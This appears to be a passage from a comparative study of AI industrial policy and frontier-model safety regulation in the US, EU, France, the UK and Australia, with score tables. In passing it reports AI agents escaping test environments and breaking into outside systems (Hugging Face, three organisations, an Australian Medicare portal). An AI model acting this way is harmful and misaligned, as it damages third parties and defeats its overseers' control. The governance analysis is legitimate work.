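Over four years, federal policy became more developmental and its safety rules also changed. If the first change caused the second, the rules should have weakened as industrial policy grew.

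| Date | Industrial policy | Federal safety policy |
|---|---|---|
| August–October 2022 | CHIPS Act; first broad controls on AI chips | No rule on frontier models |
| October 2023 | Commerce Department prepares chip awards | Mandatory reports under Order 14110 |
| November 2024 | Award to Intel | Mandatory reports continue |
| January 2025 | Order for a plan on AI leadership | Revocation of Order 14110 |
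| July–November 2025 | AI Action Plan; Intel stake; Genesis Mission | Voluntary testing |
| June 2026 | Same programmes | New voluntary framework for cyber risks |
| November 2026 | Wider chip controls | FTC inquiry continues |

The first half of this record contradicts the prediction. Biden spent far more on industrial policy than his recent predecessors and then introduced the only binding duty on frontier developers. The constraint score rose from 0 to 3. The developmental score also rose, because in early 2024 the commerce secretary set a goal of making about a fifth of the world's most advanced logic chips in the United States by 2030.

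The score then fell from 3 to 1 in one day in January 2025. The change of president explains this better than industrial policy does, because the Republican platform had promised the repeal during the 2024 campaign and Trump carried it out before the Action Plan, the Intel stake or the Genesis Mission. Both presidents wanted American companies to lead in AI, but Trump treated safety reporting as an obstacle to that goal, while Biden had treated it as compatible.

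Events under Trump alone give a fairer test because the president is the same throughout. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, describes the June 2026 order as a sharp change towards oversight. The order came after a year of growing industrial policy, so it counts against the prediction. The most obvious reason for the change is a new model's hacking ability, since the order deals almost entirely with cybersecurity.

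But the shorter review period supports the prediction. Officials had already decided that the government should test dangerous models, and concern for American competitiveness then led to a review period two-thirds shorter than they had proposed. The order likewise presents the refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" as a reason for American leadership. Industrial goals seem to have limited how strict the policy became, while whether there was a policy at all seems to have depended on the president and the perceived threat. This reading is tentative because it rests on one country and two presidents.

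### Scores for Washington, California and New York

| Item | Federal, 2022 | Federal, 2025–26 | California, 2022 | California, 2025–26 | New York, 2022 | New York, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named substantive goals | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Money for chosen firms or projects | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Pilot agency | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Discipline of supported firms | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
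| **Developmental score** | **5** | **6** | **0** | **1** | **3** | **5** |
| Arm's-length regulators | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| General rules in place of guidance | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Competition enforcement against favoured firms | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Judicial review | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Regulatory score** | **8** | **6** | **7** | **8** | **6** | **7** |
| **Constraint score on paper** | **0** | **1** | **0** | **3** | **0** | **3** |
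| **Constraint score in operation** | **0** | **1** | **0** | **3** | **0** | **2** |

The federal government's developmental score in 2022 was 5, as high as Japan's, which supports Block's argument. In 2018, DARPA announced more than $2 billion for AI research, and agencies chose the projects. There is still no single body leading AI policy, because Commerce controls chip subsidies and export licences, the Pentagon awards military contracts, and Energy runs the largest public computers.

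The regulatory score has changed more, falling from 8 to 6. In 2025 Trump brought the rules of independent agencies under White House review and dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners. The government also uses deals with individual companies, such as Intel and Nvidia, to settle matters that published rules would once have decided. Competition enforcement and the courts remain strong. In September 2025 a judge ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors, in a case the Justice Department brought in 2020.

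California has little industrial policy for AI beyond the public computing cluster proposed in SB 53. New York has more. In 2022 it offered Micron up to $5.5 billion to build chip factories if the company met job and investment targets, and it has since paid for Empire AI, a computing centre shared by the state's universities. Both states were among the plaintiffs against Google, which raises their scores for competition enforcement.

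New York's operating score is 2 because its fines are not yet available, and it will rise to 3 when the RAISE Act takes effect in January. The two states fit the usual prediction, since both were predominantly regulatory in 2022 and both now have binding rules on paper. But they had no such rules in 2022, when their regulatory scores were almost the same as now, so their regulatory orientation cannot explain the timing of the rules.

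The US federal government is one of the clearest cases in which the prediction fails. It scored as a regulatory state by three points in 2022, and the country has more frontier developers than any other, yet no binding federal safety rule applies to them. Washington did write such a rule in 2023, while its industrial policy was expanding. That weakens the argument that it stopped being a regulatory state before it had the chance to write one, which its tied 2025–26 scores might otherwise support.

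## The European Union and France: a regulator with member states that back champions

Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power under the AI Act to demand a model's withdrawal. The US Congress is still debating whether the government should be able to stop the release of a dangerous model. France had tried to soften the AI Act, partly to help a French start-up.

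### Majone's regulatory state

In *The rise of the regulatory state in Europe*, the political scientist Giandomenico Majone (1994) traces the EU's reliance on rules to its small budget. The European Community's 1990 budget was less than 1.3 percent of its members' combined GDP, and more than 80 percent of it went to farming, fisheries, regional and social programmes, and foreign aid. The Commission could not afford a large industrial policy with the rest.

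Rules cost the Commission much less, because companies pay to comply with them and national authorities bear most of the cost of enforcement. The Commission therefore had to write more rules if it wanted more influence. It introduced almost 200 environmental measures between 1967 and 1987, although the founding treaty did not mention the environment. Majone (1997) called the result an "almost pure type of regulatory state" in *From the positive to the regulatory state*.

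Governments had their own reason to accept this. If each country enforced a shared standard by itself, companies would expect their national regulator to be lenient whenever a fine might help foreign competitors. The Commission deals with companies across the EU, so one lenient decision would damage its credibility with many other companies. Majone therefore thought it would be stricter than a national regulator. If he was right, a French AI developer can expect stricter enforcement from the Commission than from a French regulator.

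Majone contrasted the regulatory state with a "positive" state, which taxes, spends, redistributes income and owns companies, rather than with Johnson's developmental state. He saw regulation as a way to correct market failures such as pollution and unsafe products, so safety rules are central to his regulatory state but not to Johnson's. Majone's theory therefore gives a more direct reason to expect an AI safety law from the EU, but that reason is the EU's shortage of money, which Johnson's distinction leaves out.

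### What the developers of the largest models must do

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It covers *general-purpose models*, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and sets stricter duties for those with *systemic risk*. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of South Korea's threshold. According to Chun and colleagues, this figure was a compromise between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶, the thresholds that the European Parliament and the Commission had wanted. A developer can argue that its model is less dangerous than its training compute suggests, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that it considers just as risky.

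Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must:

- test it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on from theft and intrusion.

The details are in a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Every signatory must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also decide in advance what level of risk they will not accept. The deadline for an initial incident report ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

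Signing is voluntary for developers. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the statutory duties and show the Commission how it does so.

Developers write their own safety frameworks, as in California, but the Commission can test the model and demand stronger precautions. A weak framework therefore protects a developer less in the EU than in California.

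### Powers the AI Office has, and the one it has used

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has had five main powers, which Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) lists:

- request information and documents;
- obtain access to a model to evaluate it;
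- require a developer to correct a fault or reduce a risk;
- in serious cases, request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model;
- fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Under the fourth power, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses its request. Unlike the South Korean ministry, it doesn't need to prove a violation first. But the Act lets developers release models without the Commission's permission, and they have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the Act.

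So far, the office has publicly used only the first power. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found the documents insufficient.

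The office was particularly interested in two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had broken into three outside organisations. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. In early December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

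It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could still treat them as a failure to assess risk, but some lawyers disagree. If those lawyers are right, the office has little power over a model until its developer releases it, even though a model can escape and do damage before then.

The Commission has been more forceful in public. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But the threat is credible only if the office can judge a model. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect. In October the Commission was still drafting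 procedural rules for fines, including limits on companies' access to the evidence against them (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

### The duties that the EU postponed

The AI Act's systemic-risk duties already apply. The EU has delayed a different part of the law, the duties for *high-risk systems*. These depend on what someone uses AI for, whereas the systemic-risk duties depend on how capable the model is.

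| | Models with systemic risk | High-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Typical case | A very large language model | Software that ranks job applicants or assesses borrowers |
| Main enforcer | AI Office | Mostly national authorities |
| Original start date | August 2025 | August 2026, or August 2027 for AI inside regulated products |
| Start date now | August 2025 | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products |

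Regulation 2026/1744, the amendment that changed the dates, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It kept the duties in Article 55, and the AI Office received its enforcement powers on 2 August. National authorities were much less prepared. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would be the single point of contact for enforcement, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

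### Mistral and the dispute of November 2023

The duties for the largest models were almost dropped during the negotiations. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose AI. France helped introduce them. In May 2022, when it chaired the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, it proposed extending some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose AI.

France's position then changed. In April 2023 three former Google and Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris, and investors, including the state investment bank Bpifrance, soon put €105 million into the company. Cédric O, a former digital minister under President Emmanuel Macron, became an adviser to Mistral and lobbied against strict rules. Germany's candidate for a national champion was Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company that announced more than $500 million in funding in early November. The economy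 minister, Robert Habeck, welcomed the funding as important for European sovereignty.

On 10 November, French officials, with German and Italian support, opposed binding rules for foundation models, the large models that developers use to build other AI products. A meeting of government negotiators broke down as a result, according to the news site Euractiv. Eight days later, Reuters reported that the three governments had agreed on a joint paper. They argued that the danger lay in how people used AI rather than in the models themselves, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct."

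| | Joint paper, November 2023 | AI Act, final text |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Follow a code of conduct | Meet statutory duties, with a code as one way to show compliance |
| Information about the model | A "model card" describing its abilities and limits | Technical documentation for authorities and for companies that build on the model |
| Severe risks | No separate statutory duties | Testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports for systemic-risk models |
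| Penalties | None at first, but possible later after breaches | Fines, available after one year |

Under "mandatory self-regulation", developers would have had to publish information in a set format, but could not have been fined at first for a dangerous model. A new AI body could have written guidelines and checked the model cards.

Parliament refused to leave the largest models to self-regulation, and negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. France and its allies got some of what they wanted. The Act relies on a code of practice for its detail and frees open models from some of the documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk. The threshold of 10²⁵ operations also helped them, because Mistral's models at the time were far below it.

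France, Germany and Italy could not block the law on their own. They had about 47 percent of the EU's population, more than the 35 percent needed to block a law in the Council, but a blocking group must also include at least four governments. Days after the deal, Macron complained that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer produce. France still joined the other 26 governments in endorsing the text in February 2024.

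The timing is good evidence that a state protects an industry in which it has a stake. France proposed rules when it had no leading developer of these models and opposed them within months of gaining one. ChatGPT's release in between offers a rival explanation, since it convinced many governments that general-purpose AI was worth competing for. But that alone doesn't explain why the strongest opposition came from the two countries with the most prominent start-ups. Industrial interest doesn't fully explain the opposition either, because Italy joined it without a developer of similar standing.

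The champions were also a poor guide to Europe's long-term interests. Weeks after the governments endorsed the Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. Some members of the European Parliament asked whether an American company had benefited from the lobbying. Later that year, Aleph Alpha's chief executive said a European language model was not enough to sustain a business, and the company shifted towards helping customers use AI.

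Studies of strategy documents did not class France's strategy as state-led and would not have predicted the French position. One reason is that the strategy predated Mistral by five years. More importantly, the French state promotes companies in ways that a strategy document may never mention, such as a bank's shareholding or a president's lobbying, so coding the text tends to miss them.

### Does the Act cover Mistral now?

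The threshold may no longer protect Mistral. The research group Epoch AI roughly estimates that Mistral Large 2, from July 2024, took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Mistral released that model before August 2025, so the duties for it start only in August 2027.

Mistral Large 3, from December 2025, has no such delay. It uses about 41 billion of its 675 billion parameters at a time, so by the usual estimate it would reach the threshold at

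10²⁵ / (6 × 4.1 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 4.1 × 10¹³ tokens,

or about 41 trillion. Mistral has not published the number of tokens, but it did say that it used 3,000 Nvidia H200 processors. At 40 percent of their peak speed these would perform about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and would reach 10²⁵ in a little over three months. A training run of that length is quite ordinary, so the model could be on either side of the line.

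This makes the European law a harder test of a government's willingness to restrain its own industry than the South Korean law, whose threshold no Korean model comes near. Mistral has also signed the code. But the incidents that have led to talk of formal investigations involved American companies, and Majone's expectation that Brussels would be tough on a European champion has not yet been tested in AI.

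### InvestAI and the turn towards industrial policy

The European Commission now aims to develop Europe's AI industry as well as regulate it. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen launched InvestAI, a programme with a target of €200 billion in AI investment, including €20 billion for "gigafactories," data centres with about 100,000 advanced processors each. The Commission's Apply AI strategy followed in October. According to Open Future's *The European Commission presents the "Apply AI" Strategy* (2025), Virkkunen introduced a "Buy European AI" preference for public purchasing when presenting the strategy and argued for giving priority to European open-source products.

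Majone's argument about money still applies. The EU's 2025 budget was about €199 billion, or roughly 1.1 percent of its GDP, so the Commission could not pay for InvestAI itself. About €150 billion of the target consists of pledges from investors and companies in the EU AI Champions Initiative. The purchasing preference would also rely on other people's money, by steering what national and local authorities buy. The EU is pursuing developmental goals largely with the tools of a regulatory state.

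France can back AI companies more directly. Bpifrance has kept investing in Mistral, including in a €1.7 billion funding round in 2025 led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. At the Paris summit, Macron also announced €109 billion of AI investment in France, though most of it came from private and foreign investors.

If industrial policy weakens safety rules, the EU's rules should have weakened after the InvestAI launch in February 2025, and some did. That same week, the Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. In November 2025 Macron and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called for a one-year delay to the high-risk duties, and the Commission proposed a delay the next day.

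In July 2025 the AI Champions Initiative, whose companies had promised most of the InvestAI money, published an open letter asking for a two-year pause of both the high-risk duties and those for general-purpose models. Mistral's chief executive signed it. The Commission eventually postponed the high-risk duties, but it refused to pause those for general-purpose models, which took effect in August 2025.

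One practical explanation is that the technical standards companies need for the high-risk duties were late, whereas the code of practice for the largest models was ready. A less flattering explanation is that the EU relaxed the high-risk duties because they are expensive for thousands of European employers, banks and manufacturers, and kept the systemic-risk duties because they fall mainly on American developers. Both explanations fit the dates, and both could be true. Only strict enforcement against a European developer would count clearly against the second.

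The same suspicion applies to von der Leyen's position. Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reports that in September 2026 she called for pacing frontier AI development. A slowdown would reduce the risks but also give European companies time to catch up.

Virkkunen is responsible for both promoting European AI and enforcing the Act, much as South Korea's science ministry has both jobs. This has not yet created an obvious conflict, because she has little to offer the American companies she supervises or to withhold from them. One could arise if a gigafactory hosts a European model above the threshold and the AI Office finds that model unsafe.

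### Scores for the EU and France

| Item | EU, 2022 | EU, 2025–26 | France, 2022 | France, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named substantive goals | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Money for chosen firms or projects | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pilot agency | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Discipline of supported firms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Developmental score** | **4** | **6** | **6** | **6** |
| Arm's-length regulators | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
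| General rules in place of guidance | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Competition enforcement against favoured firms | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Judicial review | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Regulatory score** | **7** | **7** | **7** | **7** |

The EU gets 1 point for goals in 2022 because its main dated target combined AI with cloud computing and data analysis, so a company could meet it without using AI. By 2025 it had a plan to triple data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The EU gets its second point for money because it has helped to buy AI supercomputers at sites it selected; InvestAI's promises count for little in the test. In 2022 the EU's AI grants went mainly to research groups that outside experts had ranked.

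The Commission loses a point for independence because commissioners, who are politicians, take the final decisions in competition cases. They can still resist national governments, and in 2019 they blocked a merger of the train makers Siemens and Alstom that the French and German governments wanted in order to create a European champion. EU courts also overturn Commission decisions, and in January 2022 they overturned a €1.06 billion fine on Intel.

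France's developmental score in 2022 was as high as China's and South Korea's. The French government had promised €1.5 billion for AI in 2018 and later set a target for France's share of the world market in AI built into devices. But France also has strong independent authorities, and in February 2022 its competition authority fined the state-controlled electricity company EDF €300 million. France gets only 1 point for general rules because ministers still settle some matters informally. In January 2021, for example, the finance minister's public opposition was enough to end a Canadian bid for the supermarket chain Carrefour.

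The EU's constraint score is 4, both on paper and in operation, because the Commission can already demand a model's withdrawal on safety grounds. A reader who thinks the unfinished procedure for fines makes that demand unenforceable would give a lower operating score. The rules probably cover only one domestic company, Mistral.

The EU fits the usual prediction better than any other government so far. In 2022 its regulatory score was three points higher than its developmental score, and it now has the strictest rules on severe risks. Its developmental score rose by two points as those rules took effect, so becoming more developmental did not prevent it from constraining developers.

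The AI Act also applies in France, so a separate constraint score would credit the French government with a law it tried to weaken. The government's stated position in 2023, which favoured a code without initial penalties, is more informative and would have scored 1. That score contradicts the prediction for a predominantly regulatory state, but only weakly, because France's regulatory score was one point above its developmental score. The comparison with the EU supports the prediction, because France was more developmental than the EU in 2022 and wanted weaker rules.

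## The United Kingdom and Australia: similar traditions, different stakes

France turned against binding rules for large AI models within months of gaining a developer it wanted to protect. If that was its reason, a government with less to protect should find it easier to legislate. The United Kingdom and Australia are a good test because they have similar legal systems, independent regulators and a long preference for open markets, but Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and Australia has no frontier developer.

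By early December 2026 neither country had a law in force on severe risks from frontier models. Australia had promised one, and a senior British minister had just rejected the idea.

### British regulators and the AI Security Institute

In a March 2023 white paper, Britain's Conservative government decided against a new AI law or regulator. It asked existing regulators, such as those for medicines, finance and data protection, to apply five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way to challenge decisions. The principles had no legal force. Prabhakar and colleagues report that Britain still relied on these regulators in August 2026. Each deals with AI in its own field, so none is responsible for addressing a general-purpose model's severe risks before its release.

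The government built expertise in frontier models instead of legal powers over them. In November 2023 it set up the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. AISI has more than a hundred technical experts, who test models for dangerous abilities, often before release. Its access to models provides useful evidence of what they can do. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports that two OpenAI systems beat AISI's hardest hacking test in five hours.

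But AISI gets this access only because companies agree to it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report, found ten gaps in the British system, several of which concern powers the state lacks:

| Action by an AI company | Can the British state require it? |
|---|---|
| Answer questions about its use of personal data | Yes, through the Information Commissioner |
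| Remove illegal content from a service covered by online safety law | Yes, through the regulator Ofcom |
| Give AISI a model before release | No |
| Let an independent body check its safety claims | No |
| Report serious AI safety incidents in general | No |
| Delay or withdraw a model because of severe risks | No |

In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), a speech given in October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended investment in expertise by comparing it to factory inspection. Early laws against child labour in British mills achieved little, he said, because nobody could enforce them, so in 1833 the government appointed four factory inspectors. The comparison supports hiring experts, but the inspectors also had a legal right to enter a mill, and AISI has no such right to examine a model.

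### Growth and the promised law

British policy became more developmental in January 2025, when the Labour government accepted the AI Opportunities Action Plan. In a letter to a parliamentary committee that month, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, called the plan a blueprint "to accelerate growth and improve living standards nationwide" (Kyle, 2025). The plan called for a twentyfold increase in public computing for AI by 2030, special zones where data centres would get faster approval, and a unit to support British AI companies.

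The government has since put money into it. Isambard-AI, a £225 million public supercomputer in Bristol, opened fully in July 2025 with about 5,400 Nvidia processors, slightly fewer than Japan's ABCI 3.0 has. The unit for British companies has up to £500 million, which is modest compared with the $4.5 billion of private investment that the industry attracted in Britain in 2024, by Prabhakar and colleagues' figures.

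Labour had also promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the aim in vaguer terms. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants AISI to become a regulator, notes that Kyle said Labour would work to make companies' voluntary safety commitments mandatory. The government also promised to put AISI on a statutory footing.

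No such bill appeared. In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed it to stay in line with the new Trump administration and avoid making Britain less attractive to AI companies. The same month, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. Ministers later said they wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright.

*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government still divided in the autumn of 2026 over how far the rules should go. Narayan promised in his October speech to "legislate wherever necessary," but on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law to slow or regulate frontier AI. He also opposed compulsory independent testing before release.

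### Would a law cost Britain access to models?

Reynolds mainly argued that companies might withhold their newest models from a country that regulated them. Constantin adds that, according to The Guardian, officials feared AISI could lose its early access to American systems if the government created a new regulator. If so, voluntary testing has given the companies leverage over the government, because they can withdraw access it has come to value.

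Research by the Centre for the Governance of AI gives some indication of how much access Britain might lose. It found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU (cited in Smith 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). The EU has a binding law on frontier models and Britain does not, so the gap of four percentage points suggests that such a law reduces access to a real but limited extent. Other European laws, such as those on competition, may account for part of the gap. But Britain is a smaller market than the EU, so developers might be more willing to stay out of it.

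Officials' concern for AISI is a better reason to separate testing from enforcement than to have no law. The Tony Blair Institute argues in *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* that giving AISI regulatory powers would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body, but it also supports a narrow law on frontier safety.

Reynolds also said that no country could pass such a law on its own. South Korea has already done so, although it has suspended the fines and it's possible that no model meets its threshold yet. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, replied that parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain. His committee concedes that most leading developers are outside British jurisdiction, but a company that wants British customers still has a reason to comply.

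The government itself had sought this kind of power only weeks earlier, when it proposed an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 19 October. Smith, who opposes the amendment, explains that the bill could cover an AI developer as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model. The government could then inspect the developer, order tests and impose sanctions if the developer refused, even if it was based abroad. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation and a consultation would have to follow, so the government could not use the powers as soon as parliament approved them. The powers would also cover cybersecurity but not other severe risks, such as biological weapons.

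### Australia before and after the Medicare breach

Australia had recently moved away from binding AI rules. In September 2024 the government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, but its National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped them. The plan's safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, favours existing law, with targeted new laws where needed. The government's approach then changed quickly:

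| Date in 2026 | Event | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| June | An OpenAI agent enters a Medicare data portal without permission | None |
| July | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese sets up an Office of AI and promises legislation | None on developers |
| September | OpenAI tells the government about the breach | None |
| 10 November | Albanese announces duties for frontier developers and a new regulator | None until parliament acts |

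The portal provides statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable." The government also complained that OpenAI had not told it enough.

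Under the November announcement, as summarised by White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, frontier developers would have to:

- assess the risks of their models;
- secure their systems during development and use;
- submit models to evaluation by third parties;
- report incidents to the government;
- keep publishing information about their safety and security frameworks.

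Third-party evaluation would go further than California's law, which lets a company assess its own models. But White does not mention a power to stop a release. A rapid review of the breach made 18 recommendations. EconoTimes says they include a duty to report AI systems that behave against their developers' intentions. The review also raised possible changes to criminal law for companies that fail to prevent harmful conduct.

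None of this is law. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, expects a bill in early 2027 and says the government has not specified the civil penalties, so the article's title is premature. The Australian legal scholar Henry Fraser wrote in the winter of 2026 that most of the government's newly announced AI priorities were old initiatives it had neglected for months or years, which is a reason for caution about the timetable.

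The breach probably did not persuade Australia to legislate. In his July speech, two months before the government learned of the breach, Albanese had already promised legislation for early 2027, as Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reports. But the July plans dealt mainly with data centres, copyright, jobs, online safety and defence, so the breach is a good explanation for the new duties on frontier developers. This is especially true of incident reporting, since OpenAI had taken about three months to tell the government.

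### Is it easier to bind foreign developers?

The two governments' positions fit the idea that a regulatory state more readily imposes binding rules on foreign developers when it has little to lose. The Australian duties would fall entirely on foreign companies, and in July Albanese warned against leaving national security to "the control of foreign monopolies." Britain would be regulating DeepMind, which employs many researchers in London and has a partnership with the government to give British scientists access to its models.

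Britain and Australia attracted roughly similar investment pledges per person. In September 2025 American technology companies pledged £31 billion for Britain, or about £450 per person. Australia's pledges included A$20 billion from Amazon and A$7 billion for a data centre that the Australian company NextDC planned with OpenAI. Together these two come to about £13 billion, or £470 per person. The totals are incomplete, especially for Britain, and cover different periods. Still, Albanese said in the same July speech that Australia was "serious about attracting frontier AI investment."

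Britain may have felt more exposed to American pressure. In December 2025 the United States suspended work on the technology agreement that accompanied the £31 billion of pledges, amid complaints about trade barriers such as Britain's tax on digital services. British ministers might therefore have wanted to avoid another dispute, though Reynolds's public argument was about access to models rather than investment.

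Yet fear of losing access cannot fully explain the difference, because Australia also depends on American models. Its government may be less afraid of such threats because it has already seen a foreign company withdraw a service and then return on negotiated terms. In February 2021, while parliament was considering a law to make large platforms pay for news, Facebook blocked news for Australian users. It restored the news about a week later, after the government offered amendments, and parliament passed the law.

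Britain has also been willing to confront foreign technology companies. Narayan cited a ban on using AI to make intimate images of people without their consent and a plan to ban social media for under-16s. Britain's reluctance seems specific to frontier models, where it has DeepMind, AISI's early access and hopes for American investment to protect. A comparison with Australia alone cannot show which of these three interests mattered most.

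The breach is also a rival explanation, because the agent entered an Australian government system, not a British one. British MPs knew about such incidents, and Byrne's committee used them to argue for compulsory reporting, but British ministers did not have to explain a foreign company's agent entering their own country's health data.

The comparison therefore only weakly supports the idea that foreign developers are easier to bind. It provides almost no evidence about whether Australia would restrain an Australian developer, because the country has none at the frontier.

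### Scores for Britain and Australia

| Item | UK, 2022 | UK, 2025–26 | Australia, 2022 | Australia, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named substantive goals | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Money for chosen firms or projects | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Pilot agency | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Discipline of supported firms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Developmental score** | **4** | **6** | **4** | **4** |
| Arm's-length regulators | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
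| General rules in place of guidance | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Competition enforcement against favoured firms | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Judicial review | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Regulatory score** | **8** | **8** | **8** | **8** |
| **Constraint score on paper** | **0** | **1** | **0** | **1** |
| **Constraint score in operation** | **0** | **1** | **0** | **1** |

Both countries had published general AI ambitions by 2022, but Britain funded mainly research and skills, and Australia spent little. Britain's developmental score then rose because it set a computing target with a deadline and funded selected projects. Australia's 2025 plan still set mostly general goals.

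The regulatory scores rest on long-standing institutions. In 2022 Britain's competition authority imposed binding commitments on Google, DeepMind's owner. Australia's competition authority refused to let the telecoms company Telstra share a network with a rival, months after the government had financed most of Telstra's purchase of a Pacific operator. Britain's score for independent regulators is open to question, because in January 2025 ministers replaced the competition authority's chair with a former Amazon executive as part of a drive for growth. Ministers still cannot decide the authority's cases, so Britain keeps both points.

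Britain's constraint score is based on companies' voluntary commitments and AISI's testing, and Australia's is based on official guidance. Britain's paper score leaves out the cyber amendment, which would raise the score to 3 once it becomes law. The Australian plan adds no points until parliament adopts it.

Both states were clearly regulatory in 2022, so Johnson's distinction would usually predict binding rules in both, but neither has them. The failed prediction is more serious for Britain because DeepMind develops frontier models there, although one could object that its American owner makes it a foreign company. The two states also had identical scores for 2022, so the distinction cannot explain why their governments' plans differ.

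Changes within Britain fit the prediction better, because the government retreated from its promised law as its developmental score rose. But ministers defended the retreat mainly as a way to keep American models, a different motive from protecting a national champion. If Australia passes its law with penalties, its paper score will rise to 3, as the prediction implies, but the law won't cover any domestic developers.

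## Comparing the cases and the rival explanations

The usual prediction failed in Britain, and the cases as a whole give it little support. The constraint scores in the table cover only severe risks.

| Government | Developmental, 2022 | Regulatory, 2022 | Prediction | Constraint on paper | Constraint in operation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 5 | 4 | Not binding | 2 | 2 | Right |
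| China | 6 | 5 | Not binding | 1 | 1 | Right |
| European Union | 4 | 7 | Binding | 4 | 4 | Right |
| United States (federal) | 5 | 8 | Binding | 1 | 1 | Wrong |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 8 | Binding | 1 | 1 | Wrong |
| South Korea | 6 | 6 | None (tie) | 3 | 2 | No result |
| Australia | 4 | 8 | Binding | 1 | 1 | Pending |
| France | 6 | 7 | Binding | 1 (stated position) | – | No result |

Australia's case is pending until parliament votes on the promised law, and France's score reflects only its government's position in 2023. Excluding both, three of the five predictions are correct. If France's stated position and Australia's present one are counted, three of seven are correct.

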